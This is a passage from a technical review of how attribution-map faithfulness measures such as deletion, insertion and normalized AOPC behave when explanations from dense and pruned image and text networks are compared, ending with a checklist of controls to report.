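Pruning may make this sensitivity worse. In *Lost in Pruning*, Liebenwein, Baykal and colleagues (2021) found that pruned and retrained networks could match the original's test accuracy but still be less robust to noisy or corrupted images. Blanking pixels is another unfamiliar change, so a pruned network might lose confidence faster than the original, regardless of which attribution map is used to select the pixels.

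*EvalAttAI* (Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) used a map of random noise as a baseline for comparing three CIFAR-10 networks with validation accuracies of 84%, 70% and 68%. It normalized each network's deletion and insertion curves by that network's own curve for the random map.

### The best score a network allows

Even with a random-map control, perfect maps of two networks can get different scores. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, give two linear models as an example:

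$$f_1 = 0.2x_1 + 0.3x_2 + 0.1x_3 + 0.4x_4, \qquad f_2 = 0.1x_2 + 0.7x_3 + 0.2x_4.$$

When all four features equal 1, both outputs are 1, and each feature's contribution is its weight. Deleting features from most to least important lowers $f_1$ by 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1, for an AOPC of 0.75. It lowers $f_2$ by 0.7, 0.9, 1 and 1, for an AOPC of 0.90. Deleting them in random order gives an average AOPC of 0.625 for both models, so the gains over random are 0.125 for $f_1$ and 0.275 for $f_2$.

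The second model scores higher only because it relies on fewer features. If pruning also makes a network rely on fewer features, as Suwal and colleagues hypothesize, AOPC will rise even if the maps are no more faithful.

Edin and colleagues correct for this by finding the lowest and highest AOPC that any order of deletion can produce for a given network and input:

$$\text{NAOPC} = \frac{\text{AOPC} - \text{AOPC}_{\min}}{\text{AOPC}_{\max} - \text{AOPC}_{\min}}.$$

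Both perfect maps now score 1. The limits differ widely between trained networks. On the same set of short reviews, the average upper limit was about 0.3 for one language model and 0.8 for another. When the most important words were removed first, Kendall's τ between the raw and normalized rankings of models ranged from 0.25 to 0.93 across five text datasets. For rankings of attribution methods, it ranged from 0.81 to 0.99. Normalization therefore matters much more for comparing networks than for comparing methods. Edin and colleagues recommend it even for networks that differ only in their random seed.

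Trying every ordering of the patches is impossible for images, so finding the limits requires an approximate search. Keeping the five best partial orderings at each step takes on the order of $5 \times 49^2$, or 12,000, forward passes for an image with 49 patches. The search might also find orderings that exploit a network's reaction to unusual patterns of blank patches, so the method needs testing on image classifiers.

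### Deletion and insertion on a pruned vision transformer

*Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) reports a real case in which the result of the comparison depends on the measure. Zhang removed 70% or 90% of the weights from DeiT-III, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, and retrained the pruned network for two epochs. Zhang chose the weights with Wanda, which scores each weight by its magnitude times the size of its input activations. A dense copy was retrained in the same way.

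The table gives results for an attribution method designed for transformers, tested on 2,000 images. Each gain is the difference from a random map's score, signed so that higher is better.

| Measure | Dense | Dense, retrained | 70% pruned | 90% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial confidence | 0.775 | 0.889 | 0.857 | 0.591 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.216 | 0.210 | 0.180 | 0.084 |
| Deletion divided by confidence (lower is better) | 0.265 | 0.223 | 0.197 | 0.131 |
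| Random map's deletion score | 0.394 | 0.385 | 0.317 | 0.093 |
| Deletion gain | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| Insertion | 0.599 | 0.708 | 0.662 | 0.354 |
| Insertion divided by confidence | 0.770 | 0.790 | 0.766 | 0.577 |
| Insertion gain | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.26 |

The network with 90% of its weights removed has the best deletion score, both raw and divided by confidence, yet its maps do barely better than a random order. Its insertion gain is higher than the original dense network's but lower than the retrained one's. Its insertion score divided by confidence is the worst of the four.

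Zhang attributes the low deletion scores to fragility. In a separate test, replacing a random 10% of the internal activations with their averages left the dense network with 76% of its accuracy, the 70% pruned network with 50%, and the 90% pruned network with 2%.

The smaller deletion gain at 70% sparsity is weaker evidence of worse maps. A deletion score can't fall below zero, so the gain over a random map can't exceed the random map's score. As a share of that maximum, the average gain is 45% for both dense networks, 43% at 70% sparsity and 10% at 90%. By this measure, moderate pruning hardly affected the maps, while heavy pruning left them little better than random.

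### Modular weights without simpler decisions

Zhang also tested whether pruning simplified the network's computation. The weights became more modular, meaning they split more cleanly into groups with few strong connections between them. The measure of modularity rose from 0.27 in the dense network to 0.54 at 70% sparsity and 1.03 at 90%, but retraining without pruning left it at 0.27.

Pruning did not shrink the circuits for individual classes. A circuit is a small set of internal units that still reproduces the network's decision about one class when all other units take their average activations. Across 100 classes, circuits that reproduced the decisions equally well used 15.0% of the units in the dense network and 15.8% in the retrained networks at either sparsity. The circuits of different classes also shared no fewer units than in the dense network.

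The pruned circuits contained about a third and a ninth as many weights, but only because pruning had removed weights everywhere. The small increase in units is less certain, because at 90% sparsity it disappeared in one test that replaced the removed units' activations with activations from other images instead of average activations.

Sparse weights are therefore not evidence that a network's decisions rely on fewer units. Zhang did not test convolutional networks or the removal of whole filters, so the result may not carry over to either.

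### Images that drop out of the average

Relative drops become extreme when the initial confidence is close to zero. If confidence rises from 0.01 to 0.50 after a deletion, the relative drop is −49, which lowers an average over 500 images by about 0.1. In their study of medical images, Khalid and colleagues avoid this by excluding images with an initial probability below 0.01. But they calculate AOPC separately for each network, so the set of excluded images can change as pruning lowers confidence.

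In a hypothetical example with 100 images, pruning reduces every relative drop by 0.1 and lowers the initial confidence for the hard images below the threshold.

| Images | Relative drop, dense | Relative drop, pruned |
|---|---|---|
| 50 easy images | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 50 hard images | 0.40 | 0.30, excluded |
| Reported average | 0.60 | 0.70 |

The average rises even though the result is worse for every image. In long-tailed data, the excluded images may come mostly from rare classes, which generally lose accuracy first. Excluding them could hide a difference in AOPC between rare and common classes. Khalid and colleagues found no consistent difference.

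Using only images that qualify for every network keeps the image set the same across networks, but it favours easy images. Hesse and colleagues make a similar objection to tests that use only the 250 most confidently and correctly classified images. Raw drops need no exclusions, so reporting them on the full set as well would show what happens to the excluded images.

The networks may also predict different classes for the same image. Zhang's 90% pruned network agreed with the original on only 65% of images in a separate set of 5,000. If each test uses the network's own predicted class, about a third of the comparisons will be between explanations of different classes. To avoid this, researchers can fix the class in advance or restrict the main comparison to images where the networks agree.

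### Stability, faithfulness and map sparsity

The two linear models also show why one kind of score can't replace another. Suppose $f_1$ is the dense network and $f_2$ is the pruned one, and each has a perfect map.

| Property | Measure | Dense | Pruned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability | Rank correlation between the two maps | – | −0.2 |
| Faithfulness | Normalized AOPC | 1 | 1 |
| Map sparsity | Gini index | 0.25 | 0.55 |

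Stability is low, faithfulness is unchanged and map sparsity more than doubles. These measures also change differently from one another in trained networks. When Khalid and colleagues pruned networks with SNIP, stability fell but faithfulness did not. In the ImageNette study by Suwal and colleagues, map sparsity and faithfulness peaked at different pruning levels.

Liebenwein and colleagues trained a second dense network as a reference for judging stability. For 2,000 CIFAR-10 images, they found the 10% of pixels that best preserved each network's prediction and tested the other networks on those pixels. The pruned networks resembled the dense network they came from more than the second dense network did. Retraining started from the trained values of the surviving weights, so the result may not hold for lottery tickets, whose weights are reset to their initial values.

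### A minimum report

A comparison of explanations between a dense and a pruned network should include at least the following.

1. **Raw and normalized scores.** Each network's accuracy and mean confidence belong beside them, so that readers can see why the two scores differ.
2. **A random-map control on each network.** It needs the same images, number of deleted pixels and replacement value as the real maps.
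3. **A common image set.** The report should also state which class each map explains and how many images each network lost to exclusions.
4. **The layer.** The name of the method isn't enough. Nielsen and colleagues, for example, computed Grad-CAM at the first convolutional layer instead of the last.
5. **The baseline.** A comparison that uses the network-specific baselines of Picard and colleagues also needs one that both networks share.
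6. **Repeated seeds.** With three training runs per network, a difference must be about 2.3 times the standard deviation between runs to reach significance at the 5% level in a standard t-test. Zhang's error bars cover variation between images or classes, but not between retraining runs.
7. **A retrained dense control.** If the pruned network went through retraining, a dense copy needs the same schedule and data.

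The last control, the retrained dense network, can reverse a conclusion. Zhang measured how well the units most important for a class separated its images from others, on a scale from 0.5 for chance to 1. The score was 0.853 in the original dense network, 0.773 in the retrained dense network, and 0.791 after 70% pruning and retraining. Retraining therefore caused the loss, and pruning recovered part of it. Comparing the pruned network only with the original would have made pruning look harmful. Across the measures of units, learned features and attribution maps, retraining had at least as large an effect as 70% pruning in 10 of 14 comparisons.
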